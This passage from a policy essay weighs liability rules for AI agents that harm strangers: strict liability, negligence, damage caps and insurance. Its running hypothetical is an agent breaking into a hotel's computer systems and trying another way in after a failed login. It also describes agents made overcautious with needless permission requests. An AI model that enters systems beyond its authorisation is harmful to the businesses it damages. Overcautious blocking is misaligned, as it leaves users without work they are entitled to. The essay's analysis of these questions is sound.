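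Opponents also argue liability would slow innovation. Reason's *Josh Hawley and Democrat Allies Target AI* (2025) argues that Hawley's bills would set back American AI and the economy. At the September hearing, Republican senators including Rick Scott and Joni Ernst warned against falling behind China. A Senate Judiciary Committee summary of the AI LEAD Act says, however, that the bill does not prescribe how companies must develop AI, so they can find the cheapest way to make their products safe.

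The size of the effect depends on how much developers would owe relative to their revenue. Suppose a developer has a million business customers who each pay $240 a year, and their agents cause 200 break-ins a year that cost $100,000 each. The developer would owe $20 million a year, or $20 per customer, which is about 8 per cent of its revenue. It could absorb that or raise its prices. With ten times as many break-ins, it would owe $200 million out of $240 million in revenue and might withdraw the product, as polymer suppliers did when small sales for use in implants exposed them to large lawsuits. But if an agent costs strangers almost as much as its customers pay for it, there is little reason to shield its developer from liability, unless the agent also brings large benefits that its price does not reflect.

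The warning about China is weaker for products sold in the United States, because the AI LEAD Act would also apply to foreign developers and require them to appoint a US representative to receive lawsuits. American companies could still be at a disadvantage elsewhere if liability at home made them spend more on models they sell worldwide. Collecting a judgment from a developer in China might also be difficult, although an American deployer could have to pay instead.

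Customers would probably pay for part of the liability through higher prices. Critics can reasonably complain that the law forces people to buy insurance they might not want when the victims are other customers, but when the victims are strangers, the extra $20 pays for harm that the customers' agents cause. Factkeepers' *The Legal Standard of "Strict Liability" Could Help Rein in AI* (2026) makes a similar case for shifting risk from society to the companies that profit from AI. Legal fees are a better reason for concern. If developers and victims together spent a dollar on lawyers for every dollar of compensation, the same 200 break-ins would cost $40 per customer, and only half would go to anyone whose business had stopped.

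### Overcautious agents and uncomfortable evidence

Developers could also respond to liability by making agents too cautious. Fifty requests for permission a day, at twenty seconds each, would take a user about seventeen minutes, and they would not protect the hotel if the user stopped reading them. Lawmakers can reduce this problem by refusing to excuse a developer merely because a user clicked "approve". Developers would then add only the confirmations that prevent losses.

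Ramakrishnan's more basic concern about strict liability is that developers pay for the harm their models cause but collect only part of the benefit, because some of it goes to people who never buy the product. Suppose an agent that repairs security flaws saves the public $1 million a year, earns its developer $150,000 after expenses, and causes $200,000 in accidental damage to strangers even though the developer takes proper care. Under strict liability, the developer loses $50,000 and withdraws the agent. Under negligence, the developer owes nothing and keeps selling it. Society is then $800,000 better off before counting the developer's profit, but the strangers receive no compensation. The argument favours negligence for agents with large public benefits and is less persuasive for those with small ones, such as an agent that only books hotel rooms.

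Ramakrishnan also warns that liability discourages developers from investigating and disclosing new risks, since a worrying test result may become evidence against them. Hawley and Murphy's bill could have this effect because it counts against a developer to know that its agent can hack. The words "should have known" help by making deliberate ignorance less useful. Strict liability reduces the problem further because what the developer knew matters less. The developer's records might still help a victim prove what caused the loss or support a claim for punitive damages.

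Ramakrishnan does not think any change to liability rules can adequately solve this problem and calls for regulators or independent experts to check developers' work. At the September hearing, Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the AI testing organisation Apollo Research, asked Congress to require developers to give qualified outside researchers the same access as employees, so that they could test models throughout development. These researchers could then look for the problem even if the developer did not want to.

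### Narrower ways to cover lost money

Cardozo's fear of unlimited liability is a stronger objection to covering every financial loss than to covering the hotel's. A narrower law could compensate only strangers, because customers can negotiate terms or choose another product. A bill introduced in Rhode Island's Senate in 2025 took roughly this approach. It proposed making developers strictly liable for certain injuries to people who were not using the AI system. Liability to strangers would cover the losses of which developers now bear the smallest share, but households that accept a developer's standard terms would still need protection from consumer law or a ban on unreasonable liability caps.

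Restricting claims to strangers also does little to keep the number of claimants down, since the tour guide is a stranger too. A better limit would cover only strangers whose computers, data or accounts the agent directly entered or changed. The hotel and the design studio would qualify, but the guide would not. The trading firm probably would not qualify either, even though it lost money as soon as its connection closed. Excluding the firm would be a real drawback, but courts could identify the claimants from the agent's log.

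Another design would exclude losses that only move money from one business to another. The hotel would receive $30,000 for repairs and the $20,000 of profit that no rival gained, or $50,000 in total. This would match the harm to society more closely, but the court would need accounts from every competing hotel in town. A simpler version would cover only the cost of investigation and repair. Either version would need an exception for an agent that empties a stranger's account, because the victim deserves the money back even though it has only moved to someone else.

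Caps on damages would make liability more predictable, but their effect depends heavily on how lawmakers write them. Suppose a faulty update to the agent reaches 10,000 hotels at once, and each hotel loses $100,000.

| Design | One hotel affected | 10,000 hotels affected |
|---|---|---|
| No cap | $100,000 | $1 billion |
| Destroyed value only | $50,000 | $500 million to $1 billion |
| Cap of $50,000 per victim | $50,000 | $500 million |
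| Cap of $10 million per incident | $100,000 | $10 million |

The second row gives a range because rivals gain less when their own systems are down too. With a cap per victim, the developer still bears half the loss from the faulty update. In the worked example with separate budgets, it would spend about 6.1 units on preventing such losses, compared with 9 if it bore all of them. With a cap per incident, it bears 1 per cent of the loss and spends nothing, so this type of cap removes the incentive to prevent the failures that hurt the most people. Britain's refund rule for scam victims caps refunds per claim, at a level high enough to cover nearly all eligible claims in full.

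A cap alone does not ensure that the developer can pay. A start-up with $2 million in assets could pay twenty hotels in full, but it could not pay 10,000 hotels even half of their losses. Lawmakers could require developers to carry insurance before releasing agents that can act on strangers' systems, just as most places require car owners to be insured. Insurers would then have a reason to ask how an agent responds to a failed login, and to charge more if it looks for another way in.

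Insurance for AI agents would be harder to provide than car insurance, because one update can produce thousands of claims on the same day. The Price-Anderson Act, an American law on nuclear power, offers a possible model. Since 1957, it has required operators of large reactors to carry insurance and has limited total liability for an accident. The limit makes insurance easier to obtain, but like a cap per incident, it weakens the incentive to prevent the largest accidents, so regulators have to supply much of that pressure. Nuclear inspectors know what a safe reactor looks like, but insurers and regulators of AI agents would first have to agree on a test that predicts how often an agent will cause harm, such as by breaking into a hotel's computer systems.
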